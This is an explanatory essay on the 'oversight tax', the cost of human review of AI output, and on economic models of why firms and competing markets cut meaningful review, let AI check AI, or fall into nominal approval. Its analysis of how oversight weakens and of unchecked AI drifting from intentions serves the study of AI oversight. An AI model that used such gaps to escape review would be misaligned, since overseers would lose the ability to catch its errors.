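# The cost of human oversight of AI in use, and the pressure to cut it

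## What the oversight tax is and how to calculate it

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to read invoices, screen job applicants, answer customers and write software. The systems make mistakes, so many organisations have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. The oversight tax is the total cost of this check per decision: the reviewer's wage, the delay while work waits for review, and the loss when reviewers sometimes reject output that was fine. A firm that stops checking avoids these costs and can charge less than a competitor that continues.

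Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The 28-minute difference, which includes the time spent on corrections, is the oversight tax on that brief. The same gap appears in published productivity claims. OpenAI announced in 2025 that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, according to the benchmark's own paper. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times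 even if every output were right.

### Where the term comes from

The name "oversight tax" follows "alignment tax", a term used by AI safety researchers. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines this as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. "Aligned" here means, roughly, that the system does what its developers and users intend. The entry credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with observing that we can either get people to pay such a tax, by persuasion or coordination, or make it smaller. Both approaches apply to human review. Laws and liability get people to pay for it, and cheaper checking reduces its cost.

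In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability, a development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. A developer can also spread the cost over every later use, so with enough customers it comes to almost nothing per decision.

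If a person must approve every decision, a million decisions need a million human checks, and each check costs the same however cheap the model becomes. The performance tax is the most similar to this cost, because it also recurs with every use. Leike measures it in extra computation, so a model that has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned rival has a tax of 100%. He thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

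### The parts of the tax

Written out, the tax on one decision is:

reviewer time × wage + cost of delay + cost of good output rejected + a share of the overheads

Reviewer time is the easiest part of the oversight tax to measure. Delay matters more in some trades than others; a fraud alert loses its value within minutes, unlike an annual audit. Delay also matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, because an agent may have to wait until someone approves its next step.

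Rejected good output gets less attention than it should. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that firms record four results of review separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes correct output, or escalates an ambiguous case. Needless changes can easily outnumber corrections. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of those (the catch rate) and wrongly stops 2% of the acceptable ones (the false alarm rate). Out of a thousand outputs, the reviewer then stops 12 bad ones and about 20 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm done by a false alarm, which may be a minute's rework or a lost customer.

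The overheads are the staff and tools behind the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists them in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). They include training on known failure cases, a maximum workload per shift, usability tests of the review screen, a log of every override, planted anomalies to keep reviewers alert, and audits of a fixed share of decision logs (it gives 10% as an example). Most of these costs are fixed, so they are less of a burden for a large operation than for a small one. But the EDPS also wants more than one person to check each high-stakes decision independently, which at least doubles the reviewer time for those decisions.

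### How much gets reviewed, and how well

An organisation can have a person approve every decision before it takes effect. Under selective review, a person checks only some of the output, either the riskiest cases or a random sample. Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or reverse its actions. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI call the first arrangement human-in-the-loop and the last human-on-the-loop, and add human-in-command for the wider power to decide when to use the system at all.

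People move between these forms of oversight as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, who by default must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a shift from approval to active monitoring, which fits the rise in interruptions. But the interruption rate doesn't measure the share of errors users catch. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an option between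 approval and monitoring, in which the user reads and edits the agent's whole plan before it starts. Anthropic introduced it because a task can take dozens of actions, and users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for permission.

How well selective review works depends on the method that picks the cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions from clinical audits, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to review. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.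 At $3 per review, that is $1.18 per case for GPT-5.4 and $0.89 for Sonnet 5. No clinicians took part, and both figures depend on the paper's assumption that review produces the right answer 90% of the time.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) take a different approach in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and find that a similar policy works best, one that automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people.

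All of this assumes meaningful review, which is a check by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to change the result. Nominal review exists on paper but rarely involves examining the output. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS makes much the same distinction between oversight that improves decisions and oversight that is a symbolic gesture. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, in which a computer compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many, working under targets that rewarded volume, processed them without proper review.

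An organization whose review is only nominal appears to pay the oversight tax but doesn't. A reviewer paid $60 an hour who spends three minutes on a decision costs $3.00. One who clicks "approve" after ten seconds costs 17 cents and catches almost no errors, but the records show both decisions as reviewed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests telling the two apart by the median review time, the catch rate on seeded errors (known mistakes that a manager plants in the queue), and the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions.

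### The break-even rule

A firm gains from review when

error rate × catch rate × the firm's loss per error > cost of review per decision

The left side is the loss that review prevents. Society gains when the same inequality holds for the total loss, which is the firm's loss plus the external harm to other people, such as an applicant wrongly refused a loan or a patient given the wrong prescription. Strictly, we should subtract the cost of correcting a caught error from the loss, as Lijo's version of the rule does. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts the reviewer's own mistakes, both misses and false alarms, as part of the cost of review.

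In an invented example, a firm's AI system costs $0.10 per decision. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends three minutes on each decision, so review costs $3.00. For simplicity, this leaves out delay, false alarms and overheads, which would raise the cost. The system is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and an error costs the firm $200 and other people $800.

In a thousand decisions there are 20 errors, and the reviewer stops 12 of them. That saves the firm $2,400 and society as a whole, including the firm, $12,000, for $3,000 of reviewer time. Per decision, review costs $3 and saves the firm $2.40 and society $12. The firm therefore gains 60 cents by skipping a check that would have left society $9 better off. A firm can make this choice without being reckless, simply by counting its own losses correctly, and a rival that does the same will have 60 cents per decision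 to spend on lower prices.

Review also multiplies the cost of a decision by 31, from $0.10 to $3.10, which is far more than the 10% that worried Leike. But the $0.10 leaves out the cost of errors, so the comparison makes automation look cheaper than it is. Including the firm's own losses from errors, a decision costs $4.10 without review and $4.70 with it.

Lijo uses the term "break-even defect cost" for how much an error must cost for review to pay for itself. Skipping review saves $3.00 per decision and lets through 1.2 extra errors per hundred decisions, so the break-even cost is $250 per error. The firm's own loss of $200 per error is just below that, and the total loss of $1,000 is four times as much. If liability law moved another $50 of each loss onto the firm, the firm would break even on review.

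If the system improves until it is wrong only 0.2% of the time, full review saves society $1.20 per decision but still costs $3.00, so it is no longer worth its cost to anyone.

The alternative is to review only the riskiest tenth of decisions. Suppose that tenth contains 70% of the errors. Review then costs $0.30 per decision, averaged over all decisions, and at the same catch rate it stops 42% of all errors instead of 60%.

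| What a person reviews | Error rate | Cost per decision | Firm's saving | Society's saving | Worth its cost to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 2% | $3.00 | $2.40 | $12.00 | Society only |
| Every decision | 0.2% | $3.00 | $0.24 | $1.20 | Neither |
| Riskiest tenth | 2% | $0.30 | $1.68 | $8.40 | Both |
| Riskiest tenth | 0.2% | $0.30 | $0.17 | $0.84 | Society only |

At a 2% error rate, the firm will pay for selective review without outside pressure. At 0.2% it will not, even though the benefit to society is still nearly three times the cost of the check. Better AI therefore moves the gap between the firm's interests and society's to a cheaper form of review, rather than closing it.

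This result depends heavily on the reviewed tenth holding 70% of the errors. A tenth picked at random would hold only a tenth of them, and at the 2% error rate, reviewing it would save the firm 24 cents at a cost of 30 cents. In Chatrath and colleagues' development data, the least confident half of Sonnet 5's answers held about 70% of its errors. That system was wrong on more than a quarter of the cases, so no tenth of them could have held much more than a third of its errors, but the result is still a reason not to assume that risky cases are easy to find. Risky cases may also be harder to review, in which case the 60% catch rate is too high for them.

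The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive rises sharply as errors become rare. The rows for the 0.2% error rate are therefore somewhat generous. The rule also assumes that the AI system stays as it is, though repairing it may be the cheapest remedy. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks.

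### When less review is erosion

A cut in review is erosion only when the checks that a firm drops were worth more to society than they cost. The test applies to the dropped checks alone, because an average over all checks can mislead.

Suppose the invented firm reviews everything and then cuts back to the riskiest tenth. At a 0.2% error rate, the cut is worthwhile because it saves $2.70 per decision and lets through errors that cost society $0.36. At a 2% error rate, the same cut still saves $2.70, but the extra errors cost $3.60, so society loses 90 cents per decision even though the firm has kept the most valuable checks. If the firm at the 0.2% rate then drops the last tenth, it gains 13 cents per decision and society loses 54. The share of decisions that people review falls in all three cases, so a fall by itself does little to show whether a cut is harmful. Abolishing a nominal review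 that catches nothing is not erosion either, because the harm was done earlier, when the reviewers stopped looking.

Applying the test requires knowing the error rate, and the main way to learn it is to check outputs. Lijo calculates how many checks would justify stopping. If an audit finds no errors, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about three divided by the number of outputs audited. In the example, full review stops being worthwhile for society when the error rate falls to 0.5%. To show that its system is that good, the firm would need about 600 error-free decisions in an audit, and the auditors would have to be far more thorough than a reviewer who misses four errors in ten. A firm that has stopped all checking cannot produce this evidence, which is a reason to keep checking a small random sample even where the errors caught are worth less than the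 checking costs.

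## Models of how much checking one firm will pay for

The break-even rule assumes that a firm knows what a check costs and that the reviewers it pays do the checking. Economists have examined both assumptions, and either can be false even for a firm with no competitors.

### When AI gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI can do more and more of the work, while the time people have for checking it stays limited. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) They line up all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest, and give each task i two costs:

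cost to automate = i ÷ computing scale

cost to verify = wage × time until the result is known ÷ reviewer experience

Computing scale is computing power multiplied by the knowledge AI systems can draw on. As it grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. The cost to verify doesn't depend on computing. It rises with how long it takes to tell whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. It falls with the reviewer's experience, because an expert can often recognise a bad decision without waiting for the consequences.

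A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a person's wage. It has the output checked if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will spend on checking one task. These two tests sort tasks into four zones. In the Safe Industrial Zone, tasks are cheap to automate and affordable to check. In the Runaway Risk Zone, they are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms still use AI for these tasks, a practice called unverified deployment, because they keep the savings and bear only part of the damage. In the Human Artisan Zone, people still do the work and checking it is affordable. In the Pure Tacit Zone, neither automation nor checking is affordable.

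In a simple case, the wage is 1, the budget is 0.5, experience is 1, and the time to a result equals i, so tasks that are harder to automate also take longer to judge. The firm can then afford to check every task below 0.5. At a computing scale of 0.8, it automates every task below 0.8, so the 30% of tasks between 0.5 and 0.8 run unverified. At a scale of 1, it automates every task, and half run unverified. If reviewers' experience then falls to 0.8, the firm can afford to check only the tasks below 0.4, and the unverified share rises to 60%.

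| Computing scale | Reviewer experience | Other change | Automated | Automated and checked | Automated, unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | None | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | None | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.8 | Budget rises to 0.75 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.8 | Results known in half the time | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The last two rows correspond to remedies that Catalini and colleagues propose. Stricter liability would make a firm willing to spend more on checking, and better monitoring and record-keeping would reveal errors sooner.

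They also track a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably check. In the first three rows this equals the unverified share, but the two can differ. If the tasks hardest to automate were the quickest to judge, the gap at a scale of 0.8 would still be 30%, but half of all tasks would run unverified, because people could afford to check some tasks that AI couldn't yet do. The authors acknowledge the difference and treat the unverified share as the real source of risk.

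The paper's curves are illustrations and are not fitted to data, so the model's value lies in its logic, which depends on a few strong assumptions. One is that a check costs the expert's wage for the whole wait until the truth comes out, which for a loan could be years. Catalini and colleagues defend this on the ground that the firm is paying someone to answer for the outcome, not just to spend minutes inspecting the work. This fairly describes an insurer or an auditor who signs the accounts. But a three-minute look that catches 60% of errors costs three minutes of wages, however long the loan runs. The formal model has no such partial checks, because it treats each task as either verified or not. Catalini and colleagues do expect firms to fall back on sampling as AI output grows, so some of the work in the Runaway Risk Zone would in practice get selective review.

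The core model also holds wages and the verification budget fixed. In an extension, the firm chooses the budget to minimise its spending on checking plus what it expects to pay for unverified failures. The budget rises with the firm's liability and the amount of work it gives AI, and falls as the AI's behaviour comes closer to what people want. This is close to the break-even rule. It makes the 50% figure less certain, because a firm that expands its use of AI has more at stake and should spend more on each check, while a firm whose AI has improved should spend less. The paper doesn't establish which effect is larger. It shows that a firm with no liability will cut its budget to the minimum.

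The most important assumption is that checking stays tied to human time. Suppose that, starting from the first row of the table, better tools make checking cheaper in exact proportion to automation. The unverified share would still rise at first, from 30% to 37.5% at a computing scale of 1. By then AI is doing every task, but checking continues to get cheaper, so the share falls to zero at a scale of 1.6. With the cost of checking fixed, it would have stayed at 50%. Catalini and colleagues give examples of work that is far easier to check than to produce, such as mathematical proofs and predictions of how proteins fold. Their claim that the gap will widen is therefore a forecast about checking technology, which the model assumes rather than derives.

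### Losing the people who can check

In the third row of the table, the AI hasn't changed, but the unverified share rises because the reviewers have become less experienced. Catalini and colleagues call the cause the "missing junior loop". People learn to judge work by doing it, usually starting with the routine parts, which firms automate first.

In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and on deliberate practice, and decays at a constant rate. It settles at

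(time on routine work + time on practice) ÷ rate of decay

If people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice, and the decay rate is 0.5 a year, experience settles at 1. If automation then cuts routine work to 0.3, experience gradually falls to 0.8, as in the table. The first half of that fall takes about 17 months. With a decay rate of 0.05, the first half of any such fall would take 14 years, so a firm could automate its junior work for a long time before it noticed a shortage of people able to check.

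In the model, doubling practice from 0.1 to 0.2 restores experience to 1. Catalini and colleagues think AI could supply much of this practice through realistic simulations, but they see a limit, because if we can simulate a task perfectly, we can also automate it. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the next AI system and so make the experts' own field cheaper to automate.

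The direction of the junior effect depends on the assumption that the wage is fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors assume that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so a more experienced reviewer is quicker but costs more per check. Under that assumption, a loss of experience makes checking cheaper. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, the same fall to 0.8 reduces the unverified share from 50% to about 44%, provided the firm doesn't change what it automates. A general shortage of experts could plausibly push up the pay of those who remain, as the authors mention, but the core model leaves out this effect because it has no labour market.

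*The Institutional Window* (2026) approaches lost skill from another angle and asks how many cases people must work themselves, without leaning on the machine, to stop their own ability from fading. In its basic version, which draws on a result by Singh and colleagues, people learn only from cases where the AI fails, and the required share is

rate of forgetting ÷ (rate of learning × AI failure rate + rate of forgetting)

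If people learn and forget at the same rate, they must handle 83% of cases themselves when the AI fails on one case in five, and 95% when it fails on one in twenty. The paper's estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten. A department that followed this rule would save very little by using AI.

The paper then allows for reviewers learning something from checking correct output. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless reviewers learn exactly as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. But if they learn half as much from a correct output, the figures of 83% and 95% fall to about 63% and 66%. The threat to reviewers' skills therefore depends mainly on whether they learn anything from confirming that an output is correct, and a reviewer who clicks "approve" without looking presumably doesn't.

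### When one AI checks another

A firm that can't afford human review can buy an automated check, in which another AI examines the output. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, automated checks get cheaper as computing grows, so they eventually cost less than any human reviewer, and the firm can in theory check everything.

An automated checker may make the same mistakes as the AI system it checks. Suppose the system gets 20 outputs in a thousand wrong, and the checker misses 10% of errors in general. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, two errors get through. But if both systems learned from similar data, the checker may miss 60% of this system's errors, and 12 get through. A firm that had tested the checker only on other kinds of error would still expect two. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT Sloan, Catalini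 describes the result as a false sense of confidence.

Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty. They describe how closely AI output matches what people want by a number between 0 and 1, which they call alignment. It settles at

oversight effort ÷ (oversight effort + drift × measurability gap)

where drift is the speed at which unchecked AI departs from people's intentions. When AI does the checking, they multiply drift by a penalty for shared errors, which they assume to be much greater than 1. With an oversight effort of 0.5, drift of 1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at 0.5. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 0.33 and a penalty of 10 to 0.09. Whether AI checking is a nuisance or a disaster therefore depends on a number that nobody measured for the model.

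The formula multiplies the penalty by the gap between what AI can do and what the firm can afford to check. If cheap automated checks close that gap, even an enormous penalty is multiplied by zero and has no effect. The argument therefore works only if the formula uses the true gap, measured by counting only checks that catch errors, rather than the gap in the firm's records. This is clearly the intended meaning, but the formula as written doesn't distinguish between the two.

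An automated check can still be useful even if it shares some of the AI's errors. For the invented firm in the break-even example, a checker that catches only 40% of errors would save the firm $1.60 and society $8 per decision, and would probably cost a few cents. The harm comes when a firm uses such a checker to justify dropping a better human check, or giving the AI work it would otherwise have withheld.

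Human reviewers can have this problem too. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, people who read an AI system's output before forming their own view adopt its assumptions, so their errors start to resemble the machine's. The paper treats reviewers' independence as declining with exposure, and suggests that they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer and do some work unaided to stay in practice. Both measures add reviewer time. Catalini and colleagues apply the penalty only to automated checks, so they probably overstate the advantage of human ones.

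### Why attention costs more as AI improves

A firm willing to pay for a check may not get one, because it usually can't see how hard a reviewer looked, only whether the result was right. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets almost the same results as one who checks. Bastani and Cachon call the consequence the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every error, and the firm pays a bonus for each correct result. Without checking, the result is wrong as often as the AI is. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by exactly the error rate, and is worth the effort only if

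bonus ≥ $1 ÷ error rate

The bonus must be at least $20 at an error rate of 5%, and at least $1,000 at 0.1%. A careful reviewer always ends up with a correct result, so the firm pays the bonus every time, and these amounts are also its cost per decision.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) derives the same formula for work in general. In its terms, $1 of the $20 covers the effort and the other $19 is a rent, meaning pay beyond what the effort costs. The reviewer can demand this rent because doing nothing would earn the bonus 95% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in investment work, where better AI raises the worker's rent by making a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. Because the rent a firm pays is income to the worker, the check still costs society as a whole $1.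 A firm that gives up on the check because of the $1,000 bonus may well be giving up one that is worthwhile for society.

The effect can make a worse AI system the better purchase. Suppose each error costs the firm $30,000. An AI system with a 0.1% error rate costs $30 per decision in errors without review, or $1,000 in bonuses with it. A system with a 5% error rate costs $1,500 without review but only $20 with it. The cheapest option is to use the system that makes fifty times as many errors and review its decisions, because keeping its reviewers attentive takes much smaller bonuses. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists choosing a worse system among the decisions a rational manager might make, along with delaying the adoption of better AI, or dropping review and accepting occasional failures.

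The same summary recommends AI that is predictably weak at some tasks, so that people know where to look for errors. This can save the firm a lot of money. If all the errors of the 0.1% system fell within a recognisable 2% of decisions, the error rate there would be 5%. The firm could pay a $20 bonus on those decisions alone, which would average 40 cents per decision across all decisions.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no pay scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem entirely. Their result covers bonuses for each correct answer, random spot checks, targets for overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. If pay is proportional to accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1 ÷ error rate. The proven minimum is lower for more complicated schemes, where pay must still grow without bound but may grow only with the logarithm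 of 1 ÷ error rate. As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the first minimum rises fifty-fold and the second slightly more than doubles.

Suppose the firm pays a lump sum for a batch of 1,000 decisions, but only if every result is correct. At a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer who checks nothing still gets a perfect batch 37% of the time. A lump sum of about $1,580 is enough to make checking all 1,000 worthwhile, which is $1.58 per decision instead of $1,000. For a batch of fixed size, the cost would rise again as the AI improved further, consistent with the proof. A careful reviewer who catches only 60% of errors would lose the whole payment one time in three, and would need a larger payment to make up for it. Like every scheme based on accuracy, this one also requires the firm to find out which results were wrong, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do.

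The paradox also depends on the firm being unable to take money from the reviewer. If it could pay $1 for each check and charge $1,000 for each missed error, a reviewer who caught everything would never pay the charge, and the check would cost $1 even at an error rate of 0.1%. Few employers can fine staff this way, but employers can dismiss them, and a doctor can lose a licence. People whose job is much better than their alternatives have a reason to be careful even without a bonus on every decision. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Fahn and colleagues include the threat of dismissal in their models, so their figures seem a better guide to piecework, such as labelling data, than to salaried professionals.

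These models also assume that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong, which real reviewers may not. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge the AI's ability and set their effort accordingly. It also describes work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify its output in a biased way. A reviewer who overestimates how often the AI is wrong will check its work for less pay, at least until experience corrects the belief.

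### Seeded errors as an incentive

Managers already use seeded errors to measure whether reviewers are checking the AI's output. Yin and colleagues' scheme motivates reviewers to check by paying them a bonus for each seeded error they correct. The firm deliberately makes the AI's output wrong on a small share of tasks for which the firm knows the right answer.

The reviewer can't tell which tasks contain a planted error, so has to check them all to collect the bonuses. If 5% of tasks contain one and careful checking costs $1 per task, a bonus of $20 per planted error makes the effort worthwhile, since 5% of $20 is $1. The scheme therefore costs the firm about $1 per decision, whatever the AI's own error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus for each correct result would instead cost $1,000 per decision.

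An ordinary test question, where the firm knows the answer but doesn't change the AI's output, doesn't have this effect. The AI usually answers such questions correctly, so a reviewer who approves everything will usually pass.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded errors. A firm can alter correct output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look artificial. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that people later corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. Mixing the two makes seeded errors harder to spot, which matters because a reviewer who learns to recognise them can collect every bonus and ignore the rest of the queue. A firm that doesn't control the AI can instead select tasks that the AI is known to fail, though the reviewer then sees an unrepresentative set of cases.

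Somebody must also prepare the seeded tasks, and reviewers spend time checking them without producing any usable work. If a convincing seeded error costs $5 to prepare, seeding at a 5% rate adds 25 cents per task. The firm must also remove any seeded errors the reviewer misses before somebody acts on them. This is simple for a batch of labelled images, but harder for an AI agent that takes its next step as soon as a person approves the last one.

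More seriously, the model omits false alarms. Its reviewers correct wrong output or leave it alone, but never spoil output that was right. Because the bonus depends on supplying the correct answer, the scheme is protected where reviewers write the answers themselves. But many reviewers only approve or reject, and they could reject everything, catch every seeded error and earn $1 per decision without reading anything. The firm would also need to penalize false alarms, which requires some outputs it knows are right.

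Yin and colleagues tested the approach on survey and protein data, using labels that people had checked to estimate a statistic. Their full method, which also chooses which items to send for labelling, matched the precision of the alternatives for roughly 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. These savings depend on assumed formulas for how a reviewer's effort affects the catch rate and how burdensome that effort is, and real reviewers may not respond to money as the model assumes.

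Seeding also can't make every check worth buying. It lowers the price of attention only to the cost of the effort, which is $1 in this example. By the break-even rule, a firm that loses $200 per error would still prefer no check when the error rate is 0.1%.

### When careless work suits the worker

In the models so far, AI does the task and a person reviews it. In many offices, though, the worker decides whether to use AI and whether to check its output, and the employer sees only the finished work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026). A worker can do the task by hand, or pass it to AI and either check the output or not. Because the worker's gain from delegating rises linearly with the share of work delegated, the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore cause a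 sudden jump from careful manual work to unchecked AI output.

Better AI can lead to worse work through one such jump. In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose a worker is poor at checking, and doing the task by hand takes 1 point of effort. Delegating without checking would save that point but lose 1.4 points in expected success, so this worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 points, and the worker switches. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses about a point overall, even after counting the worker's saved effort at the example's 30% weight.

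The worker delegates without checking because they have less at stake than the employer, not because of a mistake or a bias in favour of machines. Workers who are good at checking, by contrast, can become more valuable with AI than without it. Unchecked delegation also stops lowering the success rate once the AI is at least as accurate as the person it replaces. The model is therefore most worrying for work where AI is good enough to tempt people to delegate but still less accurate than they are.

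Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check and shrinks the range in which quality falls. Making the AI better or giving workers a larger stake in success has mixed effects, which depend on how good each worker is at checking.

The paper shows how a firm might estimate the model's quantities, using records from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts' findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. From these figures and the reading times, the paper estimates that the clinician spent about 107 seconds checking each AI reading and caught 9.3% of its errors. It rightly presents this as an illustration, since the percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 correct cases and the catch rate depends on a single case.

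Fahn and colleagues study how an employer responds when careful work becomes harder to get. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier, and they cite evidence of this pattern from writing and customer support. Under this assumption, workers are more tempted to settle for passable work, and the firm must pay more to overcome that temptation.

In a simple example, a job's output is worth $15 if correct and nothing if wrong. Careful work is always correct and takes $3 worth of the worker's effort. Cursory work is correct 80% of the time and takes $2 worth. Other jobs would leave the worker $1.50 better off than not working. To get careful work, the firm must pay $5 per correct output, and it keeps $10. AI then reduces the effort to $2.80 for careful work and $1.20 for cursory work. The firm must now pay $8 per correct output to get careful work,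 which leaves it $7. It does better to pay a flat $2.70, accept cursory work and keep an average of $9.30.

In this example, the firm's profit falls from $10 to $9.30 and the worker's gain after effort falls from $2 to $1.50, so both are worse off even though the AI has made both kinds of work easier. Fahn and colleagues describe this as a change from good jobs, which include judgement, verification and responsibility for quality, to bad jobs. In a review department, the firm would openly redesign the job to replace meaningful review with nominal review, and would lower the pay to match.

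A firm that foresaw this outcome would prefer to keep the AI out, but it may not be able to. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey by Challapally and colleagues (2025) in which about 40% of firms bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. A reviewer can likewise paste the output into a chatbot and ask whether it looks right.

The result reverses if AI helps careful workers more than careless ones. Suppose a tool that finds the relevant source for each claim cuts the cost of careful work from $3 to $2.20 and leaves the cost of cursory work at $2. Cutting corners now saves the worker only $0.20, down from $1. The firm can get careful work for $3.70, just enough to keep the worker from leaving, and its profit rises to $11.30.

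## Models of what competition does to checking

Suppose two firms sell AI-made loan assessments to small lenders, with the same costs and error rates as the invented firm in the break-even example. The careful firm has a person review every assessment, and the careless firm has none reviewed. Counting only the firm's own losses from errors, each decision costs the careful firm $4.70 and the careless firm $4.10. Counting everybody's losses, the costs are $11.10 and $20.10. If lenders choose by price alone, the careless firm can charge $4.69, take every customer and keep 59 cents per decision. Competition from another careless firm would then push the price down towards $4.10.

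A firm with no rivals has the same incentive to save 60 cents by skipping review, but competition makes the saving hard to refuse. A monopolist charging $8 earns $3.90 per decision without review and $3.30 with it, so its owners can afford to review out of conscience or fear of scandal. At a competitive price of $4.10, a firm that reviews loses 60 cents per decision until it closes. Catalini and colleagues regard the failure of competing firms to bear the full cost of unverified work as the central market failure of an economy that runs on AI agents.

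But the same pressure can also increase checking, as the costs of selective review show:

| Error rate | What a person reviews | Firm's cost per decision | Full cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing | $4.10 | $20.10 |
| 2% | Every decision | $4.70 | $11.10 |
| 2% | Riskiest tenth | $2.72 | $12.00 |
| 0.2% | Nothing | $0.50 | $2.10 |
| 0.2% | Every decision | $3.26 | $3.90 |
| 0.2% | Riskiest tenth | $0.63 | $1.56 |

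Price competition pushes firms towards whatever amount of review is cheapest for them, which can be more than they do now. At a 2% error rate, a firm that reviews the riskiest tenth can undercut the other two, so the careless firm has to start checking or lose its customers. At 0.2%, the careless firm is the cheapest, so competition removes even the review of the riskiest tenth, although that review is worth more to society than it costs.

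### What buyers can see

An error may also harm the lender that bought the assessment. Suppose the lender and the loan applicant each bear $400 of the $800 of external harm. Errors then cost the lender an average of $8.00 per unreviewed decision and $3.20 per reviewed one. The lender would pay up to $4.80 more for review that adds only 60 cents to the firm's cost, if it could tell which firm was reviewing its decisions.

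*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw them. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price further and drives more good cars out of the market.

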